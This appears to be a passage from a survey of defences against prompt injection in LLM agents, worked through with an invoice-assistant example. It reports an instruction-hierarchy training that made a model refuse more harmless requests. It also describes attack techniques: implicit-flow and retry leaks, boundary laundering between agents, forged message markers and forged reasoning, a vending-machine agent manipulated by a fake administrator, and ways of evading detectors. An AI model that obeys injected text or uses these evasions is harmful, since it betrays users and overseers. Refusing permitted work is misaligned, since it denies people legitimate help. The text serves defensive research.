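The labels can also record the type of answer the quarantined model gave. Costa and colleagues describe an agent that checks three emails for a meeting request and adds any meeting to the calendar. The quarantined model answers yes or no, and the planner reads the answer. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into a hidden store, and the planner passes the store's name to the calendar tool. Whoever wrote the emails can control whether a meeting appears and what the entry contains, but a single "yes" is too short to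 carry instructions for another action.

The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking.

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, no checks | 75% | 70% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Simple agent with labels and checks | 37% | 73% | 37.5% | 20% |
| FIDES with checks | 59% | 41% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding text lets the agent complete some of the tasks that label creep would otherwise block, except in travel, where many tools were already allowed to run on untrusted data. FIDES completed an average of 8 percentage points more tasks than the simple agent with checks across the four areas. With OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, the lead grew to 16 points, mainly because o1 made better use of the hidden stores.

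Some tasks succeeded for doubtful reasons. One request was to change the user's password if there had been a suspicious transaction. The planner could see the transactions' amounts and dates, but their descriptions were hidden from it. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password. This broke no rule, but the planner made the decision without reading the descriptions, which were the most relevant evidence.

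Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the simple agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either. These counts exclude cases that AgentDojo scored as successful but Costa and colleagues judged harmless, including some in which hostile text changed what the agent wrote but not what it did. So with checks, no attack broke the policies, but some may still have had other effects.

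The labelling favoured the defence because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company has no list of the fields that attackers will choose. The evaluation also left out the exception for short answers, so it gives no evidence of how safe that exception is.

### What the guarantees cover

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted data can't add an action to the program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity. Its guarantees about data are weaker, because the interpreter misses some implicit flows. Garby and colleagues found one that security researchers have known about for decades. Here it is with a rival's secret quote:

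```
cheaper = True
other   = True
if rival_quote < 1800:
    other = False
if other:
    cheaper = False
if cheaper:
    send_email("HALDEN", "A rival is below 1,800")
```

If the rival's quote is below €1,800, the program sets `other` to false, and the interpreter labels `other` as secret. The program then skips the line that would change `cheaper`, so `cheaper` keeps its public label. The email goes through even though the value of `cheaper` now reveals the secret. This leak occurs because the interpreter labels only the assignments it carries out, and here skipping an assignment reveals the information. An outsider can't write the program, so the planning model would normally have to produce such code unprompted for this leak to happen.

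The second leak involves retries. When a program fails, CaMeL has the planning model try again, in a loop that the interpreter doesn't track. Whether a policy blocked the last attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit of it, and repeated attempts could reveal the whole secret.

Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES satisfies a property called explicit secrecy, assuming the model always gives the same output for the same input. Explicit secrecy rules out copying a secret, or something computed from it, to a place where outsiders can read it, but it doesn't cover what outsiders could infer from the order of the agent's tool calls. Costa and colleagues chose it over full noninterference, a stronger property, because they argue that noninterference would amount to banning every tool with publicly visible effects once the agent had used a tool that may read secrets.

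Garby and colleagues achieve a stronger guarantee with LLMbda, a small programming language for agents that labels every value and the conversation with the model. They proved noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that run code written by a model, and checked the proof with the software Lean.

Their theorem allows for the randomness of a model's output. If a program always finishes, changing the untrusted input doesn't change the probabilities of the trusted results. If it sometimes gets stuck, for instance because a check blocks it, the two sets of probabilities can differ by at most the average chance of getting stuck. A second theorem covers programs that endorse data. Endorsement deliberately weakens the protection against untrusted data, but it can't leak secrets.

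Their test agent, Randori, avoids the retry problem by trying its program on invented data first, so any errors it learns from contain no outside text. Randori completed 65–75% of the banking tasks across three models, roughly as many as CaMeL without its policies, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and lets the planning model decide in advance which values to endorse. When Garby and colleagues stopped the model from doing this, the two models they retested completed 54% and 62.5% of the tasks, down from 65% and 75%.

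These guarantees also depend on someone labeling the sources correctly and writing policies that match what the company wants, which the proofs don't cover. CaMeL assumes that its tools are trustworthy, as Qu and colleagues noted in their ratings. All three systems trust the user's request, so if a clerk pastes a supplier's email into the chat box, they treat its contents as part of that request.

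The labels also don't guarantee that an answer is correct. Costa and colleagues point out that an email could tell the quarantined model to return an empty summary, which the agent would then send. A quarantined model that compares quotes can also give a biased assessment that still matches the program's required format.

### When the plan depends on the text

Suppose the assistant's program pays an invoice immediately if it offers an early-payment discount, and otherwise waits thirty days. A supplier who writes "2% discount today" in the email makes the program take the first branch. The clerk's request led to both branches, so the program's control flow is intact, but an outsider has decided when the money moves, a problem researchers call branch steering.

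CaMeL can label every call inside such a branch as dependent on the email, and a strict policy could then block the payment. The same policy would also block payments with legitimate discounts. The company could instead endorse the discount by checking it against Halden's contract, if the contract mentions one.

Branch steering matters more for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, since almost every step depends on what a page displays. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the two-model design to such agents. The planning model writes the whole plan at the start, with branches for what might appear, and the quarantined model reports what is on the screen. Larger commercial models kept up to 57% of their performance when allowed five attempts. A malicious page could still make the quarantined model give a false report, sending the program into a branch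 the attacker chose. Extra defences reduced this risk but did not remove it.

Other tasks have no fixed set of branches. If the clerk asks the assistant to do whatever Halden's new supplier guide requires, the planning model can't write the program before someone reads the guide. Similarly, in many of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks the resulting payment as intended. A person who trusts the file can endorse it, but the software can't make that choice on its own.

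In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, most of CaMeL's failures happened because the program had to commit too early. In several runs, an agent also requested one machine's readings over certain dates, received readings for a different machine or period, and used them, because no model looked at the result before the next step. An ordinary agent might have detected the mismatch.

### Label creep and the work of labelling

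In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) asked how far better design could reduce label creep before exceptions become necessary. They simulated teams of agents, without running any language models, on thousands of tasks of up to 20 linked tool calls. Once a simulated agent encountered sensitive data, it kept the stricter label until the task ended. They measured the share of tool calls made under that label.

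Labels spread least when agents could talk directly, because every intermediary that passed on sensitive data took on its label. Across nine network layouts, those with a larger share of the possible direct links tended to have a lower measured loss (correlation −0.96). When four of 20 calls were sensitive, sending everything through a central coordinator raised the loss by about 5 percentage points compared with an ideal network for the same task. Using more agents also helped, though the number of links to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents.

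Limiting the sensitive tools to a few agents also reduced the loss. The invoice company could do this by having one agent read suppliers' quotes and another make payments. But labels still spread in the ideal network, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that design can't replace declassification. Their measure somewhat overstates the practical damage, because a policy may well allow a call made under a strict label.

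Finer labels would also help. Costa and colleagues mention research that looks for the few messages that influenced a model's answer and regenerates the answer from those alone, which can justify a less restrictive label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that estimate how much information an output carries about its sources. Such estimates can be wrong, so a system that relied on them would lose some of the certainty that makes labels attractive.

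All of these systems need someone to describe the tools. *APPA* (2026) uses a contract for each tool, specifying how the tool's result will affect the labels and what must be true before a call, such as a minimum level of trust, an earlier step or someone's approval. Developers can add contracts gradually, because APPA accepts tools that don't have one yet. For the invoice assistant, the company would need contracts for about four tools. An office assistant connected to dozens of services would need far more, and each service might change its data format without notice.

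### Several agents

Companies increasingly build systems in which a coordinating agent hands parts of a task to specialised agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed in autumn 2026 that giving each agent its own copy of CaMeL doesn't protect the whole system.

They built one from a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The database agent and the coordinator ran the same programs as they would have without the attack, but the coordinator included the summary in its written instruction to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the entire message as a request from its user and added a call that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

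Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because text loses its untrusted label when it passes between agents. They prove that the weakness affects every hierarchy of two or more such agents in which some tool returns untrusted data, provided that users can ask for fairly ordinary combinations of steps.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into two parts. One contains the instruction, and the interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The other contains data, which keeps its labels and stays hidden from the receiving agent's planning model. For example, the coordinator would write "send the attached content to the attached recipient" and attach the summary separately.

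They tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each, in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of the tasks without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that got past the separate copies used boundary laundering.

On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, separate copies of CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, the drops were 13.4 points and a further 0.85. Companies that already accept CaMeL's restrictions would therefore lose little more performance by closing this gap. However, multi-CaMeL still uses CaMeL's interpreter, so it also fails to account for skipped assignments. It also covers only strict hierarchies, in which each agent takes instructions from a single parent.

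### Rules about the whole plan

CaMeL applies its policies to one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a duty such as notifying the finance director after a large payment. But its planning model writes a complete program, and other software can check that program before it runs.

CaMeLoT, the extension that Nikolaou and colleagues presented in autumn 2026, makes use of this. It turns the program into a map of every path that execution could take, marking which tools each path calls and where their arguments come from. A model checker, a tool that searches all the paths for a violation, then tests the map against rules in temporal logic. The notification rule might be:

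AG(large_payment → AF notified)

AG means "at every point on every path", and AF means "eventually, on every path". If the program pays €7,000 in one branch but omits the notification there, the checker returns that branch as a counterexample. CaMeLoT then sends a description of the problem to the planning model and requests a repaired program. At this stage, the assistant hasn't moved any money, and the company hasn't paid for the model calls that the faulty plan would have used.

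The check shows only that the program contains the notification. The email could still fail to arrive, or the program could stop halfway. CaMeL still checks rules that depend on actual values, such as the day's total under R2, while the program runs. CaMeLoT treats a loop as if it could repeat any number of times, so it may reject a safe program. It can use a language model to extract rules from a user's request, but this brings back the risk of mistranslation.

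### What is in use

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers building their own agents. The announcement, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), describes the feature as experimental, and developers have to switch it on.

It explains the design with an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An attacker's report contains a false system message telling the agent to read a file of passwords and post the contents as a public comment. If the agent obeys and reads the file, the contents carry a "private" label. The comment tool accepts only public data, so FIDES blocks the comment, or asks a person to approve it if the developer has chosen that option.

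By default, a quarantined model handles untrusted text and the main model doesn't see it. But if a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES treats its results as trusted and public. In the invoice assistant, one forgotten label on the email tool would let a stranger's account number pass as trusted data. This is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's default denial, and Microsoft has asked developers whether it should make unlabelled tools untrusted instead. Microsoft also acknowledges label creep, which means that once untrusted text enters the main model's context, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer removes the text.

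In August 2026, an article in SC Media by a writer at the security company Sophos reported that no mainstream harness had adopted CaMeL or the two-model pattern. It named Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub's Copilot agent and Gemini CLI among those without either, and found no version of CaMeL ready for production use. This is consistent with Microsoft's release, because Agent Framework is a toolkit, not a finished agent. A company that wants its invoice assistant to track where data came from can start from Microsoft's software, but it has to label its own mailbox, register and payment tool.

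## Teaching models which instructions to obey

Most agents in use have neither the labels nor the separate planner of CaMeL and FIDES, so they depend on the model to ignore instructions from untrusted sources. Developers train models to do this, but someone must first decide whose instructions the model should obey.

### Who may command the agent

Instruction authority is the right to tell an agent what to do. It depends on both who gives the instruction and what it concerns. In the invoice company, management sets rules R1 to R3. The clerk may request searches, emails and payments within those rules, and a manager may approve a payment above €5,000. Halden has no authority of its own to instruct the assistant, but the clerk can tell the assistant to follow a document such as Halden's supplier guide. The assistant should then follow the guide only within the limits of the clerk's own authority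 and for the purpose he intended.

*Ghost in the Context* states the principle that a text's authority comes from its source, not its wording, so an email headed "company policy" has only the authority of an email. Ordinary software can apply this principle by checking the source, but a model has to learn to give the source label more weight than a convincing sentence.

### The instruction hierarchy

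*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full control of the machine. It proposed teaching models to rank instructions by source, with the developer's system message first, followed by the user's messages, the model's own earlier outputs and, last, tool results such as web pages and emails.

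The ranking matters only when instructions conflict. For example, a developer might set up a chatbot to sell cars. If a user asks it to speak Spanish, the model should comply because the request fits the developer's purpose, which makes it an "aligned" instruction. Telling the chatbot to forget its instructions and sell a car for $1 is "misaligned." The model should ignore misaligned instructions and carry on, or refuse if it can't carry on without them.

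Wallace and colleagues built their training examples in two ways. For aligned instructions, they took a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" and split it into pieces. They put the pieces at different levels of the hierarchy, then trained the model to give the same answer as it would to the whole request. For misaligned instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. With web searches, this worked as follows:

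1. Take an existing conversation in which a model searches the web and answers the user.
2. Have a second model write an instruction into the search results. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, has trained this model to confuse the first.
3. Train the first model to produce its original answer anyway.

Tasks such as translation needed a different method, because the model should never follow instructions in the text it is translating. The researchers generated answers with an added system message that told the model to treat any instructions in the text as data. They discarded the examples in which the model still followed the injected instructions, then trained it on the remaining answers without the added message.

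The researchers applied this training to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its resistance improved by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training, including injections in the results of tools other than web browsing. Describing the ranking in a system message, without any training, worked much less well. But the trained model refused more harmless requests on two tests that the researchers had designed to check for this.

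The training, however, was cruder than the idea of authority. It taught the model never to follow an instruction it found while browsing or using a tool, so the clerk could not delegate anything to Halden's guide. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) later refined the ranking, using five levels and penalising severe violations more heavily during training. It treats the ban on tool results overriding a platform's safety rules as a "no write up" rule. Biba's strict policy uses the same kind of rule to protect important files from less trusted programs, but Biba's system would enforce it, while a model only learns to favour it.

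A model trained to follow an instruction hierarchy also depends on the harness to label text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) discusses ChatInject, an attack that forges the markers between messages so that part of a tool result looks like a message from a more privileged sender. Training makes this forgery more useful to an attacker, because the model has learned to give more weight to privileged text.

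### StruQ: two channels

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) addresses the forgery problem with a system that takes the instruction and the data as two separate inputs, much as modern database software takes a command separately from the values a user typed.

A short program, the front-end, joins the two inputs with reserved markers. It deletes any copies of the markers from the data, repeating until none remain. If it made only one pass, an attacker could write one marker inside another, and deleting the inner one would join the halves of the outer one.

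The researchers then trained a model on this format. About half of the examples were ordinary ones. A quarter had a stray instruction added to the data. The last quarter had a false answer followed by a new instruction, to imitate an attacker who pretends that the first task is over. Examples without any data stayed unchanged. The correct answer always responded to the real instruction and ignored the planted one. If x is the attacked input and y₊ the correct answer, training minimises

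L = −log p(y₊ | x),

which means it raises the probability of the correct answer.

The experiment used two small open models and 208 tasks, with a planted instruction to print "Hacked". The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Llama, before → after | Mistral, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| False answer with genuine markers | 96% → 0% | 96% → 0% |
| Text that another model writes and improves | 97% → 9% | 100% → 36% |
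| Text optimised using the model's internals | 97% → 58% | 99% → 56% |

StruQ hardly changed the quality of ordinary answers. It stopped nearly all the attacks written by hand, but did much worse against text that a program had tailored to each task. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that StruQ is not fully secure. The test was also narrow, since the models had no tools and the attacker only wanted them to output a word.

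### SecAlign: learning from the wrong answer

In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) trace StruQ's weakness to its training objective. The formula above rewards the right answer but includes no wrong ones. That would be enough for a program choosing between "spam" and "not spam", because raising the probability of one lowers the other. But a language model has many possible answers, so the right one can become more likely while the one the attacker wants stays likely too.

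SecAlign therefore trains on triples: an attacked input x, the answer y₊ to the real instruction, and the answer y₋ to the planted one. Nobody has to judge which answer is better, since the security rule settles it. According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), SecAlign uses a method called Direct Preference Optimization. In its standard form, this compares the model p with a frozen copy p₀ from before the training:

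m = log [p(y₊ | x) / p₀(y₊ | x)] − log [p(y₋ | x) / p₀(y₋ | x)]

L = −log [1 / (1 + e^(−βm))]

The margin m grows when the right answer becomes more likely than it was, or the wrong answer less likely. The constant β controls how far the model may drift from its frozen copy. At the start the two models are identical, so m = 0 and L ≈ 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the right answer and halves the probability of the wrong one, m = log 4. With β = 1, L then falls to about 0.22.

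Chen and colleagues trained five models on two simple kinds of attack and tested them on six. No hand-written attack succeeded. Optimised attacks mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time, under a quarter of their success rate against StruQ. The models remained about as useful as before.

They later used an improved version to build Meta SecAlign, an open model with 70 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers). They describe it as more robust than existing industry products, especially for agents. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Meta SecAlign resisted fixed attacks much better than attacks that a program revised after each attempt.

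StruQ and SecAlign were designed for models that answer directly. Newer models often write hundreds or thousands of words of reasoning first, and both methods would have to train on all of it. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) avoids this by training the model's internal state instead. The method runs the model on the same input with and without an injection, and penalises any difference in the model's state over the last few tokens before it starts to respond.

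This is a learned, approximate version of noninterference, because the model should end up in the same state whatever the stranger wrote. On one benchmark, fixed attacks succeeded 29.6% of the time against the open model GPT-OSS-20B trained this way, compared with 4.4% when it was trained on full answers, but the new method did better against an attacker that could learn. Shah and colleagues tested single answers, not agents with tools.

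### GPT-Red: training against an attacker that learns

All of these methods depend on the attacks in their training data, and a model can learn to resist those particular attacks without learning to resist others. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe OpenAI's attempt to keep producing new ones. GPT-Red is a model trained to attack other models while they train to resist it. A round of this training, called self-play, runs as follows:

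1. The system picks a task, a defending model and a goal for the attacker, such as sending a secret key to an outside address.
2. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it, up to a limited number of tries.
3. Software and judging models check that the final attack obeys the limits. GPT-Red may alter one tool result or a few ordinary files, but not a privileged file such as AGENTS.md, where a user keeps standing instructions for a coding agent. An invalid attack earns nothing.
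4. The system inserts the attack, and the defender continues with its task.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack reaches its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Step 5 matters because a defender rewarded only for resisting could learn to refuse everything. The limits in step 3 also matter because they treat AGENTS.md as having authority delegated by the user. This is safe only as long as no outsider can edit the file.

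In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow style of attack. Training against many defenders made it look for each one's weaknesses. GPT-Red began with crude orders to ignore previous instructions and later learned to forge the defender's reasoning. In one example, a search result contains a fake version of the private notes a model writes before acting, with a reference to a nonexistent policy and the conclusion that the model must run a command. The defender treats the notes as its own. The 2024 hierarchy ranks a model's own outputs above tool results, so the forgery raises the attacker's text by one level.

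GPT-Red also attacked an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut an item's price to $0.50, order a new product worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. The attack used invented message details to appear to come from a trusted administrator. The agent inferred the sender's authority from the wording, and a program that checked the sender's account could have prevented this mistake.

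OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which then resisted 95.9% of forged-reasoning attacks in one test. On the same test, GPT-5.1, which had learned the hierarchy without self-play, resisted 5.2%. When the researchers left whole kinds of tasks and attacks out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks, depending on the test. In scenarios from a public hacking contest, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded.

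These are OpenAI's own figures, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in much more than their exposure to GPT-Red. A smaller experiment that varied the attacker provides better evidence for the method. Defenders became more robust, and improved faster, when they trained against an attacker that was also learning than when they trained against one whose abilities stayed fixed.

### Detectors in front of the model

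A company that rents its model can't retrain it, but it can screen what the model reads. An injection detector is usually a smaller model that labels each email or web page as clean or suspect before the text enters the agent's context. PromptGuard and PIGuard are detectors of this kind. They are trained on known injections, so they detect features that those injections share, such as commands and phrases about ignoring earlier instructions.

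He and colleagues show how an attacker can avoid those features. Instead of ordering the agent to forward a report, the text can mention that this morning's meeting highlighted the need to get the report to an outside auditor. An agent may act on that sentence even though it contains no command. Other detectors analyse behaviour instead of wording. MELON, for example, compares the agent's tool calls with those from a hidden second run. He and colleagues' attacking program also evaded this kind of detector, using text that told the model to finish its normal security routine before doing what the attacker wanted.

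False alarms can limit a detector's usefulness even when nobody tries to evade it. Suppose the invoice assistant receives 10,000 emails a year, ten of them containing injections, and a detector catches 90% of injections but flags 1% of legitimate emails. The detector will raise nine correct alarms and about 100 false ones. A clerk who sees about eleven false alarms for every real one may stop checking them closely.

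The harm from a false alarm depends on what the harness does next. Blocking the email leaves a supplier unpaid. Deleting only the suspicious sentence keeps the invoice but may remove a legitimate request, such as one to quote a reference number. Even a correct alarm can do harm, because an attacker who adds a hostile line to a shared document can get the whole document blocked. He and colleagues therefore measure how often attacks succeed and how often the agent completes the user's task, both with and without an attack. A detector that stops an attack by ending the task lowers the completion rate under attack.

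He and colleagues propose their own alternative, RETA, which trains the agent to reason after each tool result about whether its next action follows from the user's request. An attacker can't change that request, no matter how many times they reword an email. But the check still relies on the model's judgment, which it makes after reading the attacker's text.

### Rules that get lost on the way

A model can't obey a rule that isn't in its input. *Ghost in the Context* defines policy-carriage integrity as the property that every applicable trusted rule is still in the model's input, with its meaning and target intact, just before the model acts. A harness can break this property in three ways when it shortens a long history.

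- *Eviction:* the rule disappears.
- *Weakening:* a summary turns "payments above €5,000 need a manager's approval" into "seek approval for large payments where appropriate".
- *Misbinding:* the rule survives but attaches to the wrong thing. "Don't pay this supplier until the goods arrive" was about Halden, but after the shortening, "this supplier" seems to mean Norvik.

A summary that makes a rule stricter than the original counts as a loss of usefulness, not of security.

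The paper measures the problem using recorded histories of 1,672 points at which customer-service agents built with the toolkit AutoGen called the model, and 324 actions by the coding agent OpenHands. None of these histories came close to filling the available space, so the experiment replayed them with artificially tight limits and a rule inserted either in a protected system section or as an ordinary early message. Pressure is the amount of other material divided by the space reserved for it, so a pressure above 1 means that something has to be removed. The table shows how often the rule remained.

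| Where the rule was, and how the harness shortened the history | Pressure 0.5 | Pressure 1 | Pressure 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected section (AutoGen and OpenHands) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary message, AutoGen with a message buffer | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Ordinary message, AutoGen keeping the start and end | 43% | 15% | 1% |
| Ordinary message, AutoGen with a token limit | 15% | 0% | 0% |
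| Ordinary message, OpenHands dropping old material | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary message, OpenHands summarising | 100% | 0% | 0% |

These rates were measured under pressure that the experimenter imposed, so they don't show how often working agents lose their rules. The evidence on whether losing a rule leads to bad behaviour is mixed. In supplementary tests that left the rule out, GLM, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models sometimes proposed forbidden actions in a task about disclosing documents. In a stricter test of 90 runs with five models, the rule was missing or damaged in 20 runs, but no model proposed a forbidden action in any run. The tool descriptions still contained hints of the policy in every run, which may have helped.

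For the invoice assistant, R1 to R3 are fairly safe because they are in the system prompt. An instruction the clerk typed this morning, such as "hold Halden's payments until I've checked the delivery", is more exposed because many harnesses would store it as ordinary conversation.

The proposed fix is to store trusted rules outside the conversation and reserve space for them. Before each model call, the harness identifies which rules could apply, inserts them word for word and checks that they all fit. If they don't, it stops or asks for help instead of trimming them. In 25 of 48 test cases, the applicable rules didn't fit, and the agent stopped in all 25 instead of continuing with an incomplete set, as it did without the check. A more elaborate design from the same paper, ControlCapsule, showed no measured advantage over this simple procedure. Both designs still need a monitor to check the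 action itself, because a model can break a rule it has just received.

### A preference is not a guarantee

Critics of trained defences argue that training on examples changes only probabilities, so it can't guarantee that a model will resist an attack nobody has written yet. An attacker can also keep trying. If each of 100 differently worded emails had an independent 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. By contrast, a monitor that checks R1 would refuse the attacker's account all 100 times. The developers largely concede the point. The 2024 hierarchy paper says its models probably remain vulnerable to powerful attacks, and Kurakin and colleagues could still make the most robust models they tested follow planted instructions.

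A model can also do well on these tests without considering whether a command is authorised. It might refuse an injected transfer because it looks like theft, but obey an equally unauthorised command that looks harmless. Kurakin and colleagues therefore gave their attacker harmless goals, such as logging someone's vital signs during a task about booking a tutor. They note that harmless steps can add up to an attack. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine, but together they amount to ransomware.

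The argument for training is that it can cover work that formal rules can't. A monitor needs a rule to check, and nobody can write one for every sentence in an email or every choice of emphasis in a summary. CaMeL needs a plan before anyone reads the mail, so it can't handle a request to do whatever Halden's new guide requires. A well-trained model could follow the order-number format on page two of the guide and ignore the new bank account on page four, because the clerk meant to let the guide decide only the format.

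Training and enforcement can also be combined without interfering with each other. If the model misjudges page four and outputs a payment to the new account, a monitor enforcing R1 will still block it. If page four contains a request for a friendlier tone towards Halden in the monthly supplier report, no rule applies, and the company depends entirely on the model's training.

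## Manipulation that contains no instructions

Training a model to ignore commands from third parties does little against manipulation that contains no commands. For example, if a supplier praises its own reliability in text that an invoice assistant reads, the praise can change which supplier gets the order, even though it contains no command to filter out or refuse.

### Defining judgment integrity

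Judgment integrity, one of the four properties that Qu and colleagues proposed, rules out this kind of influence. To state it precisely, let q be the user's question, d the untrusted data the agent must read to answer it, and J(q, d) the agent's answer. Write d ⊕ δ for the same data with something added. The agent has judgment integrity if

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

for every task-irrelevant addition δ. An addition is task-irrelevant if a correct reasoner would give the same answer with or without it.

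This requirement is weaker than noninterference, which would require the same answer whatever the suppliers wrote. Suppliers may influence the answer through their prices and delivery dates, but not through padding. A model's answers vary from run to run, so experiments compare how often it gives each answer over many trials.

Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to order a pallet of paper from whichever of three approved suppliers makes the best offer. All three offer the same paper on the same day. Norvik quotes €1,790, Halden €1,840 and Tresk €1,980. From the quotes alone, the assistant picks Norvik. Tresk then adds a paragraph calling itself the name that leading offices trust, and the assistant picks Tresk, so the company pays €190 more.

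The order breaks none of R1 to R3, so the monitor allows it. Labels don't help much either. FIDES would mark both a fair comparison and the swayed one as dependent on untrusted text, so a policy that blocked one would block the other. StruQ and SecAlign train models to resist planted commands, but Qu and colleagues point out that this guarantees nothing about a model's assessments.

### Who decides what is irrelevant

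The definition relies on a correct reasoner, and a company that had one would use it instead of the assistant. The company can apply the definition without one when the goods are identical and the cheapest offer is plainly the best. But if the paper being sold varied in quality, people at the company might disagree about which offer was best, and therefore about which sentences in a quote were irrelevant.

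Qu and colleagues anticipate the objection that judgment integrity is too vague to be useful. They reply that explicit treatment matters more when a property is hard to formalise, and that defining this one exposes a gap in existing defences. That is a good reason to have the concept, but it doesn't give companies a way to test for judgment integrity.

The company can settle part of the question by writing down its criteria, such as price, delivery date, paper weight and its own record of past deliveries. Anything else in a quote is then irrelevant by policy, though the policy may leave out something that matters. Some additions to a quote are still hard to classify.

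A manipulative claim can be true but selective. Tresk writes that all its June deliveries arrived on time and leaves out July, when half were late. If the assistant has the full record, the claim adds no information and should have no effect. Without the record, the claim is weak evidence, because Tresk chose which month to report. If the evidence is too weak to make Tresk's offer the best, an assistant that switches to Tresk violates the definition. But if the assistant scores suppliers out of ten, and a correct reasoner would raise Tresk's score from six to seven, the claim is relevant and the formula does not stop the assistant from raising the score to ten.

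*A fake review.* Tresk encloses a glowing letter from a customer who doesn't exist. The letter doesn't make Tresk's paper any better, so it is irrelevant to the true answer. Qu and colleagues count planted product reviews as attacks on judgment. But a careful person who had only the quote might also believe the letter. The assistant may be reasoning well from false data, in which case it needs a way to check the letter.

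*A real discount, timed to exploit the agent.* Tresk notices that the assistant orders as soon as it has an acceptable offer, so it sends a genuine discount that expires in ten minutes, before the other suppliers have replied. Because price is relevant, the formula lets the discount determine the choice. But Tresk has manipulated how much evidence the assistant collects, and the formula considers only the evidence collected. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) describes a related effect, in which persuading an agent of something unrelated to its task changed how it later gathered evidence, even though its final output looked normal.

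*A persuasive but sound argument.* Suppose Norvik's pallet costs slightly more than Halden's but holds many more sheets. Both quotes give the number of sheets, but the assistant compares only the price per pallet and picks Halden. Norvik then adds a sentence working out the price per sheet, and the assistant switches. A correct reasoner would have picked Norvik without that sentence, because it contains no new facts. The definition therefore treats the sentence as "irrelevant" and the switch as a violation. The definition works better if it counts only changes that move the agent away from the correct answer.

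These cases suggest a rough distinction. Legitimate persuasion gives an agent a true reason and influences it about as much as that reason justifies. False data gives the agent a reason that would be good if it were true. Manipulation influences the agent without giving it a reason, or more than the reason justifies.

### Agents that choose products

Most of the evidence on purchases comes from simulated shops, where researchers can keep the products the same and change one sentence. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much such a sentence is worth in money. They showed a model two products with matching prices, ratings and specifications, added one sentence to one of them, and raised that product's price in steps of a few percent, up to 26%. The product with the added sentence appeared first half the time, and each product in a pair carried the sentence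 equally often.

If S(g) is the share of trials in which the model picks the product with the sentence when it costs a fraction g more, the sentence's price equivalent is

PE = the smallest g at which S(g) ≤ ½.

The table shows results for headphones, from a study with 113,472 trials in total. A price equivalent of 13%, for example, means that the model favours the product until it costs 13% more than its rival. Jev is the commercial decision model that Dong and colleagues studied.

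| Sentence | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-seller, "chosen by over 10,000 customers" | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% | 2.0% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | 0% | 0% | 0.3% |
| 9 in 10 buyers keep it (rival: 1 in 10 returns it) | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% | 0% |

The last row is the clearest failure of judgment integrity, because both products come with the same fact, worded differently. The other rows are harder to interpret, because Buecheler and colleagues stipulated that every sentence was true, and having 10,000 customers is some evidence of quality. A low figure can also mean that a model weights price heavily, as Claude Sonnet did, rather than that the sentence had no effect.

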